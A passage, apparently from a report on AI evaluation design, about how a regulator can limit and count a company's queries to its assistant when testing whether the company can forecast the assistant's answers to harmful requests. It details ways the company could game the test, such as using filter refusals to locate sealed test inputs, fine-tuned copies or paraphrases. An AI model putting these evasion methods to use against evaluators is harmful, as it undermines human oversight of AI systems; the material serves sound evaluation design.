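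A forecaster needs only a few of these follow-ups, and they are hard to define by topic. For one Llama model, five to ten were enough for a score of about 0.9. Replacing them with unrelated pieces of text worked less well but still gave useful information. Withholding token probabilities may not help much either. In a trial with GPT-3.5, Sam and colleagues estimated the probabilities from repeated samples, and the score fell by less than two points out of 100.

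A forecaster can get a high score this way without knowing why the model is right or wrong. Sam and colleagues say they treat the responses as abstract inputs to a predictor, not as explanations of the model's behaviour.

The regulator's rule has to name questions such as "Are you confident about your last answer?" because a rule based on distance can miss them. That question has none of the form's five slots, so its distance from a test input is undefined, and a rule that forbids queries within two slots doesn't cover it. Yet it can reveal a lot about a test input that appears earlier in the conversation. The rule should therefore count a call as a query on a test input if that input appears anywhere in the assistant's context.

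A hypothetical question can get around a narrow rule in the same way. The company might ask, "If somebody sent you the following request, would you help?" In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer such questions about their own behaviour. For example, they asked a model whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options, then checked its answer by giving it the choice in a separate conversation. Before training, the models did no better than always guessing the most common response. Training raised GPT-4o's average accuracy on new datasets from 32.6 to 49.4 percent.

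Binder and colleagues also compared models trained on the same facts about a Llama model's behaviour. The Llama model predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o was more capable. This suggests that asking the target model can reveal information missing from its recorded answers. The advantage appeared only on simple tasks, and the models were poor at predicting properties of long outputs such as stories. But whether the assistant will say Yes or No is a simple property, so the regulator should count a hypothetical question about a test input as a query on that input.

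### Copies, colleagues and helpers

The company has the assistant's weights and can run them on its own machines, outside any server that the regulator controls. An exact copy behaves like the original. A compressed copy can differ only slightly, though the company might argue that it is a different model. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B with a copy that stores each weight in 5.7 bits on average instead of 16. The researchers took the original's responses to 15 prompts and checked at each step which token the copy would have chosen next. The copy's choice matched the original's 98.1 percent of the time, and the remaining differences were minor changes of style.

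That copy was unusually faithful. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that a compressed model can keep roughly the same overall accuracy while many of its answers switch from right to wrong or the reverse. If the company relied on such a copy, it would get some forecasts wrong, but it would still be reading off answers instead of predicting them. Runs on any copy should therefore count as queries, however much the company has compressed it.

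Running a fine-tuned copy of the model should count as a query too. Otherwise, a company could train a copy of its assistant to forecast the original and describe every run as a run of its forecasting tool. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned copies of models to predict themselves, and the training changed the copies' behaviour only slightly.

The previous release of the assistant is a harder case. It may have started from the same weights, and its answers are informative, but the company doesn't know in advance which of them the new version would also give. Working out what has changed requires some of the understanding that the test is meant to measure. One reasonable compromise would be to allow queries to the old version on most inputs, record them, and forbid them on the test inputs.

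The regulator also has to decide whose queries count. Suppose a tester in another department keeps using the assistant during the evaluation and mentions to the forecasting team that the assistant helps anyone who claims to own the system. The team has learned from her queries without making any. The same happens if the team gives part of the work to an AI agent, which calls the assistant 300 times and returns a summary. If the assistant is already in limited release, the team could also learn from customers' conversations with it.

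The simplest approach is to count any query whose result reaches the forecasting team, no matter who made it. The rest of the company can then work as usual, as long as the team stays separate. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a similar arrangement, the clean team, whose members can see confidential information but stay out of their organisation's competitive decisions. In a prediction evaluation, the forecasters would be the separate team. Without good records, the regulator would have to take the company's word that they stayed separate.

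### Answers collected before the test

In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland include a limit on model access in their definition of forecasting. A reasoning model M receives a prompt P, writes reasoning R and gives an answer A. The forecaster sees this one run and must predict b(M, P, A), a statistic of how M answers a set of related prompts, without running M on any of them.

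The forecaster has two tasks. In the first, the related prompt is P itself, and the forecaster predicts the probability that another run would give the same answer. In the second, each related prompt is P with one piece of text removed, and the forecaster predicts how much less often M would then give answer A.

The researchers ran each prompt ten times to find the true values. If seven of the ten runs give the same answer, each of those seven agrees with six of the other nine, so the true value for the first task is 6/9, or 0.67. For the second task, they also ran every shortened prompt ten times. If the answer appears in eight of ten runs on the full prompt but only two of ten without a certain sentence, the value for that sentence is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75.

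The ban on related prompts applies only when the forecaster makes its forecast. To train the forecaster, the researchers ran the target model in the same way on thousands of other prompts. The first task used 4,500 prompts with ten runs each, or 45,000 runs. The second task's 281 test prompts had 16,320 removable pieces between them, and at that rate the full set of 5,628 prompts would have taken over three million runs.

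They compared the trained forecaster with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same single run but had no training on the target model's other answers. The table gives rank correlations between forecasts and true values, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two are in the same order.

| Target model and task | Trained forecaster | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Think, same answer again | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
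| OLMo-3-7B-Think, text removed | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, same answer again | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, text removed | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.52 |

The trained forecaster won all four comparisons, using less than a ten-thousandth of the estimated computing power of the other two. This is a good result for the researchers, who wanted forecasts that take little computing power. It would be an unfair test of understanding, because the trained forecaster had learned from tens of thousands or even millions of earlier runs and the other two had seen one.

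Further experiments on the OLMo model suggest that much of the advantage came from earlier answers to similar prompts. The researchers had three datasets: factual claims, logic puzzles and mathematical word problems. When they trained the forecaster on two and tested it on the third, the correlations on the first task were only 0.24, 0.005 and 0.12. After some further training on answers from the third dataset, they rose to 0.54, 0.44 and 0.19. The forecaster did generalise when the training and test prompts were more alike. When the researchers trained it on other kinds of claim and tested it on numerical claims, it still beat both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

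In a prediction evaluation, the forecaster would normally not see any runs on a test input. The researchers tried a version of the first task in which the forecaster saw only the prompt. The forecaster's correlation fell to 0.35, which was still about as good as that of the two larger models after reading the whole run.

The forecaster also started from the target model's own weights, so it was a fine-tuned copy. A rule against copies would have weakened it without making it useless. When the researchers started from random weights and trained it for the full run, it scored 0.48 on the first task, still better than either of the larger models. On the second task it scored only 0.53, well below both.

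If the regulator counted only queries made after the evaluation began, the company could bring a forecaster like this one and report zero queries. The regulator cannot undo the earlier queries, and the company needed many of them to build and test its assistant. But it can require the company to declare them and hand over the recorded answers, then write the test taking those answers into account. It can also forbid tools that the company has trained on the assistant's answers, or allow them only if the company discloses what they are and how it made them. Otherwise the regulator could not tell whether it was testing the company's understanding or the tool.

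### A model clause

The regulator could put these decisions into a clause like this:

A query is any use of the target model, or of a copy of it, that returns information about the target model's behaviour. Copies include compressed and fine-tuned versions, and any forecasting tool that started from the target model's weights. The information may be an answer, reasoning text, a token probability, an activation, or anything computed from these. Each sampled answer is a separate query. If the target model or copy receives a test input, in any wording or language, the use is a query on that test input, whatever the forecaster asks. A query counts towards the forecaster's budget, whoever or whatever makes it, if any of the information reaches the forecaster between the start of the evaluation and the submission of its predictions. The forecaster must declare all earlier queries whose results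 it holds, and any tool trained on the target model's answers. It may use such a tool only with the administrator's written permission.

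## Forbidding inputs that are too close to the test

The clause above stops the company from showing the assistant a test input, but the company could still show it something very similar. An exclusion rule is meant to prevent this, either by banning a category of inputs or by setting a minimum distance from the test inputs, called the exclusion radius. Ideally the regulator would forbid exactly those queries whose answers reveal a test answer. It can't identify them without running the assistant on both the query and the test input, so it has to judge by how similar the two look. Every measure of similarity lets some revealing queries through and blocks some harmless ones.

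### Measuring distance

Suppose one test input on the five-slot form reads: "A student wants help to gain access to a hospital server, gives a forgotten password as the reason, and asks for step-by-step instructions. Do you help?" The company could get around the rule by paraphrasing this question, translating it, or splitting it into parts. To split it, the company could ask whether the assistant helps students get into servers, and then whether a forgotten password is a good enough reason.

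| Measure | Paraphrase | Translation | Question split into parts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Misses | Misses | Misses | One changed comma defeats it |
| Shared word sequences | Mostly misses | Misses | Catches copied fragments only | Blocks questions that share stock wording |
| Edit distance | Mostly misses | Misses | Misses | Rates all questions from a long template as close |
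| Embedding similarity | Mostly catches | Catches if the embedding covers both languages | Often misses | Blocks questions that only share a topic |
| Slots changed | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | Counts a synonym as a full change |
| Task category | Catches | Catches | Catches if each part stays in the category | Blocks a great deal, and somebody must judge borderline cases |
| Similarity of the model's responses | Catches if the model responds alike | Catches if the model responds alike | Often misses | Unrelated questions can get the same answer |

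Developers often check training data for benchmark questions by searching for shared word sequences. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, describes a search for training documents that shared an 8-gram (a run of eight words or word pieces) with a benchmark question. The search flagged at most 0.026 percent of the documents in any dataset, but it could not detect documents that reworded the same problem.

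The same method would also block too much on the five-slot form. The ending "and asks for step-by-step instructions. Do you help?" is eight words long, so the rule would forbid all 50,625 questions that end this way. Of these, 38,416 differ from the test input in all four other slots.

Edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, has a similar problem with templates. In ALMANACS, Mills and colleagues found that slot phrases made up only 27 percent of the words in an average question. Two questions from the same template can therefore share most of their wording even if they differ in all five slots.

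Counting slots avoids this but ignores meaning. Changing "a hired security tester" to "a paid penetration tester" counts as one slot, the same as changing it to "a student". Counting slots also works only for questions on the form. For free text, the regulator could forbid a whole category of task. Chan describes a split by category, suggesting that the test evaluations could cover different chemical weapons from the initial ones.

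The regulator cannot safely refuse queries based on the similarity of the assistant's responses, even though those responses are what the company has to predict. If the regulator blocked every query whose answer matched the test answer, the company could learn the test answer from each refusal. The measure is more useful beforehand, for checking on other inputs whether questions that look alike also get similar answers.

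### What searches for rephrased questions have found

Researchers who look for leaked benchmark questions in training data have measured how well some of these methods work. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, which are texts that use different words to pose essentially the same problem as a test question or to supply the idea needed to solve it.

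They then ran several standard filters on the duplicates they had confirmed. The best filter, which looks for matching strings of 50 characters, removed 6.5 percent of the duplicates of problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. All the filters together removed 10.9 percent of those duplicates, and only 0.6 percent of the duplicates for MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. The Olmo team had already filtered its data, which probably removed some of the easier duplicates, so the filters might do better on unfiltered text. Even so, a regulator that relied on word matching would miss most rephrased test questions.

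Embeddings did better, but only as a first step. Spiesberger and colleagues looked at the texts closest to each benchmark question by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Of the texts scoring above 0.8, between 60 and 85 percent were real duplicates. The closest text was a duplicate for only 28 percent of the CodeForces problems, but 76 percent of the problems had at least one duplicate among the 100 closest texts in each dataset.

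For this reason they had a language model judge the closest texts, and they checked its verdicts against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It recognised at least 96 percent of the pairs they considered equivalent and wrongly flagged at most 5.5 percent of the non-duplicates. It was worse at pairs in which one problem covered only part of the other, missing 30 percent of these for CodeForces and 17 percent for MBPP. A similar check might therefore miss a test question that a forecaster submits in parts. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) makes a related point about training data, where fragments of solutions and records of discussions can still point to an answer after the question is deleted.

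The regulator could apply the same two steps to its 200 free-text requests, using embeddings to find the test inputs closest to each query and a language model to judge whether the query gives one away. But if the judge compared each query with ten test inputs and wrongly flagged 5.5 percent of harmless pairs, it would block about 43 percent of harmless queries, assuming its errors were independent. Spiesberger and colleagues reduced false alarms by having a stronger model recheck the flagged pairs. To catch questions split across several messages, the judge should also read the whole conversation, because each message may look harmless on its own.

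Spiesberger and colleagues also tested which training texts improve a model's score on a benchmark. They trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the problems in a reasoning benchmark called MuSR, and its accuracy rose from 66 percent to between 86 and 88 percent. When they trained it instead on non-duplicate texts with similar embeddings, accuracy stayed between 65 and 69 percent. So a ban based only on embeddings could deprive the company of many queries that would have revealed nothing about the test.

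But the duplicates raised accuracy just as much on the other half of the benchmark. The effect was weaker or absent on the two other benchmarks tested. These experiments concern a model learning to solve problems, not a forecaster predicting another model's answers. Still, they suggest that forbidding the neighbours of each test input may not be enough if the company can query other inputs made in the same way.

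### Setting the radius from pilot data

The regulator can find a radius by measuring the distance at which copying stops being useful. It picks, say, 200 questions from the form and keeps them out of the test. For each one it makes five variants, with one, two, three, four and five slots changed at random. It runs the assistant on all 1,200 questions and records the probability of Yes for each.

For each distance, the regulator then calculates the mean squared difference between the original questions' probabilities and their variants'. This is the error a company would make by copying the answer to a question at that distance. The regulator plots this error against distance and compares it with the error from giving the average answer every time. The radius is the largest distance at which copying has the lower error. If the assistant returns only a sampled Yes or No, the regulator has to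 run each question many times, because random variation in the copied answers would otherwise make copying look worse than it is.

The result for the five-slot form can be worked out in advance if each phrase moves the probability by a fixed amount. Let V be the variance of the probabilities across the form, which is also the mean squared error from always giving the average. Each slot contributes V/5 on average. Replacing a phrase with a different one creates a mean squared difference of 2 × (15/14) × V/5, or about 0.43V, where the factor 15/14 allows for the new phrase never being the same as the old one. The error from copying a question d slots away is therefore

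0.43 × d × V

This is 0.86V at two slots and 1.29V at three, so copying beats the average up to a distance of two slots. The regulator would therefore set a radius of two.

With a real assistant, copying may fail at a distance of one if the phrases interact strongly, because changing one phrase can alter the effect of all the others. ALMANACS suggests that the radius also depends on the topic and the model. For the smaller of its two target models, copying the nearest training answer cut the mean absolute error on hiring decisions from 0.20 to 0.11, but raised it on moral dilemmas from 0.24 to 0.26. On harmful requests, copying cut the error from 0.25 to 0.22 for the smaller model and from 0.27 to 0.20 for the larger one. The regulator therefore needs pilot data from the assistant and the type of request it is testing.

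Copying a single answer is also the weakest form of interpolation. The company's 500 queries allow it to average ten answers for each of the 50 test inputs. A question three slots away still shares two phrases with the test input. In the average, the effects of the shared phrases remain while those of the changed ones largely cancel. Under the same assumptions, the mean squared errors, as a percentage of the error from always giving the average answer, are:

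| Slots changed | Copying one answer | Averaging ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 8 |
| 2 | 86 | 25 |
| 3 | 129 | 50 |
| 4 | 171 | 83 |
| 5 | 214 | 125 |

With a radius of two, the company could still halve its error by averaging answers from three slots away. The regulator should therefore repeat the pilot with the best interpolation the query budget allows. In this example, that would lead to a radius of four.

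### How much of the form a radius forbids

A larger radius quickly uses up the form. If n questions lie within the radius of one test input, then 50 randomly chosen test inputs forbid on average a share of

1 − (1 − n/759,375)^50

| Radius | Questions around each test input | Share of the form forbidden | Questions still permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 0.5% | about 756,000 |
| 2 | 2,031 | 12.5% | about 664,000 |
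| 3 | 29,471 | 86% | about 105,000 |
| 4 | 221,551 | over 99.99% | almost certainly none |

A radius of four would forbid every query on the form. The regulator could use fewer test inputs, since ten of them with a radius of three would forbid only about 33 percent of possible inputs. But a score based on ten test inputs depends heavily on luck.

Widening the radius stops copying and makes averaging less useful, but it does nothing against a surrogate as long as every phrase still appears in some permitted question. At a radius of three, the roughly 105,000 permitted questions still include every phrase.

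A radius also protects less if the company knows which slots matter. Suppose only the reason affects the assistant's answer. The company can query an input that has the same reason but differs in three other slots, which puts it outside a radius of two, and copy the answer. The regulator would not see this in its pilot plot, because changing slots at random produces the same average error whether one slot matters or all five do. Knowing that only the reason matters takes some insight, but the company could then copy every answer without knowing what effect any reason has.

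### Reserving phrases for the test

The regulator can avoid both problems by reserving 3 of the 15 phrases in each slot and forbidding queries that contain any of them. The company may then ask any of the 12^5 = 248,832 questions made from the other 12 phrases in each slot. The regulator draws its 50 test inputs from the 3^5 = 243 questions made only of reserved phrases, so each test input differs from every permitted question in all five slots.

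This category rule forbids 67 percent of the form, which is less than a radius of three forbids, yet it protects the test better. Averaging the answers to inputs five slots away predicts worse than always giving the overall average, and a simple surrogate fails on the reserved phrases, as it would on ALMANACS's held-out phrases.

The regulator can make the test less severe by mixing reserved and ordinary phrases. There are 38,880 questions with three reserved phrases and two ordinary ones, and each differs from every permitted question in at least three slots. The company can learn the effects of the two ordinary phrases from its queries, but has to predict the effects of the other three.

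The regulator's choice of which phrases to reserve matters as much as the number it reserves. If it reserves "a hired security tester" but leaves "a paid penetration tester" available, the company can query the model with the second phrase and use the result to predict its behaviour with the first. A test question can then differ from every permitted question in five slots and still be little more than a paraphrase of one of them. The regulator should group phrases with similar meanings and reserve whole groups.

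But if the reserved phrases have nothing in common with the others, even a company that understands its assistant may have no basis for a forecast, the outcome Chan warns against. Suppose the company has worked out that the assistant helps anyone who claims the owner's permission. It should then be able to forecast the effect of "the owner's lawyer" without having tried that phrase. No sharp line separates a phrase like this from a synonym, so the regulator has to use judgement.

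### How biologists split their data

Biologists who use machine learning to predict the properties of proteins have dealt with the same problem. If they divide their data at random, many test proteins have close relatives in the training data. Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina note in *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL* (2025) that many models for predicting whether two proteins interact did very well on random splits, but were often close to random guessing on pairs that bore little resemblance to the training data.

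They also describe a shortcut in predicting whether a mutation is harmful. If mutations of the same protein appear in both training and test data, a model can do very well by taking a majority vote among that protein's training examples. A company does the same thing if it forecasts No for every question about a hospital server because most such questions got a No. Keeping each query a certain distance from each test input would not prevent this, but reserving "a hospital server" and its synonyms would.

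DataSAIL is a software tool that clusters similar items and assigns each cluster to the training data or the test data, keeping the similarity between the two sets as low as it can. Joeres and colleagues prove that finding the best split is NP-hard, so no known efficient method is guaranteed to find it in every case, and their tool looks for a good split instead. In their tests on molecular data, performance generally dropped more when the training and test items were less similar.

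They also criticise an earlier measure of leakage, which averages each test item's similarity to its closest training item. They instead add up the similarities between all pairs of items on different sides of the split. This difference also matters for a query budget, because an exclusion radius controls only how close the nearest query is, while a company that averages ten answers benefits from all ten. A regulator comparing two exclusion rules should look at both the closest query's similarity to the test and the total similarity of all the queries.

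Some biological data come in pairs, such as a drug and the protein it acts on. When a split puts the drug in the training data and the protein in the test data, DataSAIL has to discard the pair. Similarly, under the category rule, the company may not ask the 510,300 questions on the form that mix reserved and ordinary phrases, and the strictest version of the test cannot use them either.

The regulator could keep many of these questions by reserving phrases in only one slot, but this would protect only that slot. *Information leakage in enzyme-substrate prediction* describes splitting data by protein alone or by small molecule alone, which reduced leakage for whichever one the researchers split by. On the five-slot form, a test question with one reserved phrase can differ from a permitted query in only that slot.

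### The argument over buffer zones in map-making

Ecologists have argued for years about whether rules like these make a test too hard. They might map the amount of living wood across a forest using measurements from a few hundred sites, then check the map by holding back some sites and predicting them from the others. Nearby sites tend to be alike, so some ecologists put a buffer around each test site and ignore all training data inside it. The documentation for the *cv_buffer* function, part of a software package for such tests, recommends a buffer as wide as the range of spatial autocorrelation, the distance beyond which sites no longer tend to be alike.

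The ecologists' buffer is stricter than the radius from the pilot data because it extends until the correlation between two answers has disappeared. Copying stops beating the average sooner, when that correlation falls below one half.

In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (2021), Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues argued that such buffers make maps look much worse than they are. They treated an existing biomass map of a 928 by 1,642 kilometre part of the Amazon as the truth. They then drew 500 sites, built a new map from them, and compared its actual error with each checking method's estimate. They did this 500 times for each of three ways of choosing the sites.

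Wadoux and colleagues used a buffer with a radius of 350 kilometres, so a single one could cover about a quarter of the area. Using the buffer severely overestimated the map's error every time. Holding back sites at random gave nearly correct estimates of the error when the sites were spread over the whole area, but underestimated it when they were clustered. Wadoux and colleagues explain that a buffer tests the map only in places far from any measurement, while most of the map may be close to one. They recommend testing the map on a separate random sample of sites from the whole area, however close those sites are to the training sites.

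Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, repeated and extended the simulation. They agree that a random sample of the whole area is best and that buffers and similar methods are usually too pessimistic, but they don't recommend that ecologists return to random splits. When no such sample is available, they propose choosing the split so that test sites are about as far from the training data as the places where people will use the map. This method gave reliable estimates in three of their four scenarios. In the fourth, where the map covered an entirely new region, the method still made the map look too accurate.

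This objection applies to prediction evaluations if the regulator wants to know how accurate the company's forecasts will be for ordinary use. A test in which every question is five slots from anything the company has tried would underestimate that accuracy. The regulator could instead sample requests from a limited release, measure how far each lies from the company's original 500 requests, and choose test inputs with the same spread of distances.

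The objection is weaker if the regulator wants to know whether the company understands its assistant. Linnenbrink and colleagues limit their advice to maps made for prediction, and say that models meant to explain probably need tests that force extrapolation. A regulator that needs both kinds of information can use one set of test inputs at ordinary distances and another of reserved phrases, and report the scores separately. A company that does well on the first set and badly on the second can forecast familiar requests but has shown little understanding.

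### What a refusal gives away

The regulator also has to decide how to enforce the rule. If the company already has the test inputs, the regulator can refuse queries that are too close, because the company knows where the forbidden zones are. If the test inputs are still sealed, many of them would have a query within two slots by chance. The regulator could try to prevent this with a filter that refuses such queries, but the company would learn from each refusal that its query was close to a test input.

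The company can use these refusals to find the test input exactly. With 50 test inputs and a radius of two, a random question has a 12.5 percent chance of refusal, so the company can expect one after about eight attempts. The refused question is almost certainly two slots from a test input. The company then changes each slot in turn. Changing a phrase that the test input shares raises the distance to three, so the assistant answers, while the filter usually still refuses if the company changes one of the other two.

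The company now knows which three phrases are right. It changes one of them, which puts the question three slots away, so the question gets an answer. It then tries the other phrases in one of the two unknown slots. When it finds the right phrase, the distance falls back to two and the filter blocks the question again. The same method works for the last slot. The whole search takes about 30 attempts on average, or somewhat more if another test input's zone interferes.

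If only answered questions count towards the budget, 500 queries would locate roughly 20 of the 50 test inputs. Many of the answers would also be for inputs three slots away from a test input, so the company could use them to interpolate. The filter would therefore undo much of the benefit of sealing the test.

Fitness apps have had the same problem. Some let users hide the parts of their recorded runs near home. In 2018 The Register's *New strife for Strava* reported that anyone could work out the centre of one app's circular hidden zone from three points where the visible tracks stopped. *A Run a Day Won't Keep the Hacker Away* (2022) found that attacks could still reveal the places that major services' zones were meant to protect.

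The Register reported two suggested fixes, a zone of random size and a zone centred away from the user's home. A regulator could also move its forbidden zones off-centre, but they would then have to be larger. On the five-slot form, a zone centred one slot away from a test input needs a radius of three to cover everything within two slots of that input, and 50 such zones forbid 86 percent of the form's possible inputs.

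The regulator could also add decoy zones around questions that are not in the test, which would make the company's search less productive but would not prevent it. With 50 decoys, about half the centres that the company locates would be real, and the forbidden share of the form would rise from 12.5 to 23.5 percent. With 150 decoys, only a quarter would be real, and the forbidden share would be 41 percent.

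A published category ban avoids the problem, because the company learns nothing new from a refusal if the regulator has announced the reserved phrases in advance. But the company does learn what the test will be about, and it will probably query the permitted phrases closest in meaning to the reserved ones. The ban works only if the regulator has reserved whole groups of similar phrases. It must also cover the reserved phrases and their synonyms wherever they appear, or the company could ask about them in free text.

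The regulator can also answer every query and check distances in the log afterwards. This reveals nothing about a sealed test, but the company keeps any answers it got for inputs close to the test. With 500 random queries, only about 13 of 50 test inputs would have no query within two slots, too few for a reliable score. With 200 sealed test inputs, there would be about 52. The regulator should score all 200 and report the 52 separately, because if only the 52 counted, the company could keep a weakness out of the test by querying near it.

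For a sealed test, publishing a ban on groups of phrases and checking the log afterwards is probably safer than using a secret filter. The regulator can use the check to find synonyms it forgot to ban.

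## Setting the number of queries

An exclusion rule limits which inputs the company may try on its assistant, but the regulator must also decide how many it may try. If the limit is too high, the company can fit a surrogate that covers the whole form, and if it is too low, even a company that understands its assistant cannot check its ideas. The regulator should first decide what counts as one query, because a limit of 500 can be too high or too low depending on that definition.

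### The unit

Every obvious unit has a loophole:

| Unit | How the company can stretch it | How the regulator can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | Put 40 questions in one prompt, or request ten answers at once | Count answers |
| Distinct inputs | Run each input thousands of times to learn its exact probability | Cap the runs per input |
| Sampled answers | Ask for 40 verdicts in one answer, or read token probabilities | Allow one question per prompt and withhold probabilities |
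| Conversation turns | Ask several questions in each turn | Count the questions in a turn |
| Tokens | Ask only for one-word answers | Add a cap on the number of answers |

A limit on tokens leaves a large loophole, because a forecaster can ask many more questions by keeping them short. A question on the five-slot form takes roughly 30 tokens, so a budget of 500,000 tokens would allow about 16,000 such questions answered Yes or No, compared with about 500 exchanges of 1,000 tokens each.

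Token probabilities can reduce the number of queries further. Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) needed only one pass through a model per prompt to find the probability that it would give one particular sentence of harmful instructions. To find the probability of useful instructions in any wording, they had to draw 100 answers per prompt, or 500 for some substances. With 10,000 prompts, that came to at least a million answers.

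For the running case, the best unit is probably one sampled answer to one question, with token probabilities withheld and all the team's accounts sharing one budget.

To estimate how often the assistant helps across the whole form, the company should ask many questions once each rather than a few questions many times. With 500 random questions asked once each, the standard error is at most about 0.022. With 50 random questions asked ten times each, it can be as high as 0.07, because the result depends on which 50 questions the company picked. Repeats are more useful when the company wants the probability for one particular question, such as a close neighbour of a test input.

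### Counting what a surrogate needs

The regulator can work out how many numbers a surrogate has to learn for the five-slot form. If each phrase has a fixed effect, the surrogate has to learn 71, the same as the number of queries counted earlier. If pairs of phrases also interact, it has to learn another 1,960, because there are 10 pairs of slots and each pair has 14 × 14 combinations of alternative phrases, for a total of 2,031.

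If each query returns a probability, one query can supply one of these numbers, and the budget determines which shortcuts are open:

| Budget | What the company can fit |
|---|---|
| Under 71 | Some phrase effects |
| 71 to 2,030 | Every phrase effect and some interactions |
| 2,031 to 29,470 | Every interaction between two phrases |
| 29,471 or more | Every interaction among three phrases |

So 500 queries that return probabilities are far too many if the regulator wants to prevent the forecaster from building an additive surrogate, which has only the 71 fixed effects.

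Sampled answers are much less informative. Suppose each phrase shifts the probability of Yes by a fixed amount, and the company fits k numbers to n sampled answers by ordinary regression. The mean squared error due to chance is then about

0.25 × k / n

where 0.25 is the variance of a single answer when the assistant says Yes half the time. For a typical error of 0.1, the company would need about 1,775 answers to fit the additive surrogate and about 50,800 to fit all the pairs. With 500 answers, the additive surrogate's typical error would be 0.19. But 0.25 is the worst case. If the assistant nearly always gives the same answer to the same question, one sampled answer is almost as informative as a probability, and the company needs far fewer.

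A company also needs fewer queries if it already knows something about the phrases. Suppose it sorts the 15 phrases in each slot into three groups by meaning and assumes that phrases in a group have the same effect. An additive surrogate then has only 11 numbers to learn, and a surrogate that includes all the pairs has 51. With 500 sampled answers, the chance error of the 11-number version would be about 0.07, but its forecasts would also be wrong wherever phrases in the same group had different effects. A language model could sort the phrases in seconds. The regulator should therefore treat 71 and 2,031 as the requirements for a company that knows nothing about the phrases, and expect a real company to need fewer queries.

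### Counting what an average needs

Some forecasts need no surrogate at all. Suppose the regulator asks only what share of the test inputs will get help. If the company may draw its queries from the same source as the test inputs, it can measure this share directly. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far the measured rate is likely to be from the true one. For n random queries,

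P(error of ε or more) ≤ 2 × e^(−2nε²)

To be within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, the company needs n = ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²), or 738 queries. With 500 queries, it can get within about 6 points with the same confidence. The number of possible questions does not appear in the formula, so 738 queries are enough whether the form has a thousand questions or a billion.

A company that can sample from the test distribution can therefore forecast an overall rate easily with any realistic number of queries. OpenAI's simulated deployments, which Williams and colleagues used to forecast rates of misbehaviour, work in much the same way. The regulator should instead score forecasts for individual inputs, because a company that knows only the average would have to give every input the same forecast.

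The regulator could also ask for separate rates, such as one for each of the 15 systems on the form. The company would need more queries for these, and how many more depends on how much the groups overlap. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, studied this problem for a model that an evaluator can query but not inspect. They call each source of test questions an environment. To estimate a model's error rate in all m environments to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, their method needs a number of queries proportional to

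(1 + V) × ln(m/δ) / ε²

V measures how well one pool of queries can fit every environment, and lower values mean a better fit. For a pool q and an environment p, the mismatch is the average over q of (p/q − 1)², where p/q is how many times as likely a question is in the environment as in the pool. V is the largest mismatch across the environments when the evaluator chooses the pool that minimises it. If all the environments are identical, V is zero.

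The 15 systems don't overlap, because a question about a home router reveals nothing certain about hospital servers. The best pool has the same number of queries for each system, which makes V equal to 14. By Hoeffding's inequality, allowing for 15 chances of error, the company would need 1,280 queries per system, or 19,200 in all.

Now suppose the 15 groups are types of customer, each asking a different half of the questions on the form. A random query is useful for about half the groups. The company counts each answer twice for the groups that ask that question and ignores it for the others. V is at most 1, and the same calculation gives 5,118 queries. For 1,000 such groups, it gives about 8,500, compared with 2.1 million if the company measured each group separately.

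Wu and colleagues also prove lower bounds on the number of queries. When the environments have nothing in common, every method needs a number of queries proportional to m/ε², even if the evaluator wants only the worst environment's rate. The logarithm of m is also unavoidable in general, even if the evaluator chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. They show that the dependence on V is unavoidable under a condition on how the queries cover rare inputs, but leave open whether that condition is necessary.

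The formula requires the pool to include every kind of question that an environment can produce. If the test consists of questions containing the reserved phrases, and an exclusion rule forbids all such questions, no permitted pool meets this requirement. Reweighting the answers then cannot work, however many queries the forecaster is allowed, and the company needs some other reason to expect the assistant to behave similarly on permitted and forbidden questions.

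### Claims about every input

Averages become easy to estimate with a few hundred queries, but a claim that the assistant never helps does not. Wu and colleagues proved this for small logic circuits whose inputs are strings of b bits, counting an output of 1 as a failure. No evaluator limited to T queries can reliably estimate the number of failures to within M for every such circuit if

T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2^b / 4

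"Reliably" here means with a probability of at least two thirds.

The proof compares a circuit that never fails with one that fails on a single block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs, placed at random. If the inequality holds, all T queries miss the block with probability at least 3/4. The two circuits then give the same answers, so any estimate will be off by more than M for at least one of them. Choosing the queries adaptively doesn't help, because the evaluator can't tell the circuits apart until a query hits the block.

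By the same calculation, the company would probably miss a hidden block of 379 failures among the form's 759,375 questions if it had 500 queries. Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks but prove theirs only for circuits. A real assistant may also fail in more regular ways, which would make the failures easier to find.

A few queries can tell an evaluator about inputs nobody has tried if the evaluator knows what kind of rule the model follows. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which compute whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If the evaluator knows that the model computes some parity function, ten random queries will therefore expose an incorrect guess about which one with probability 1023/1024.

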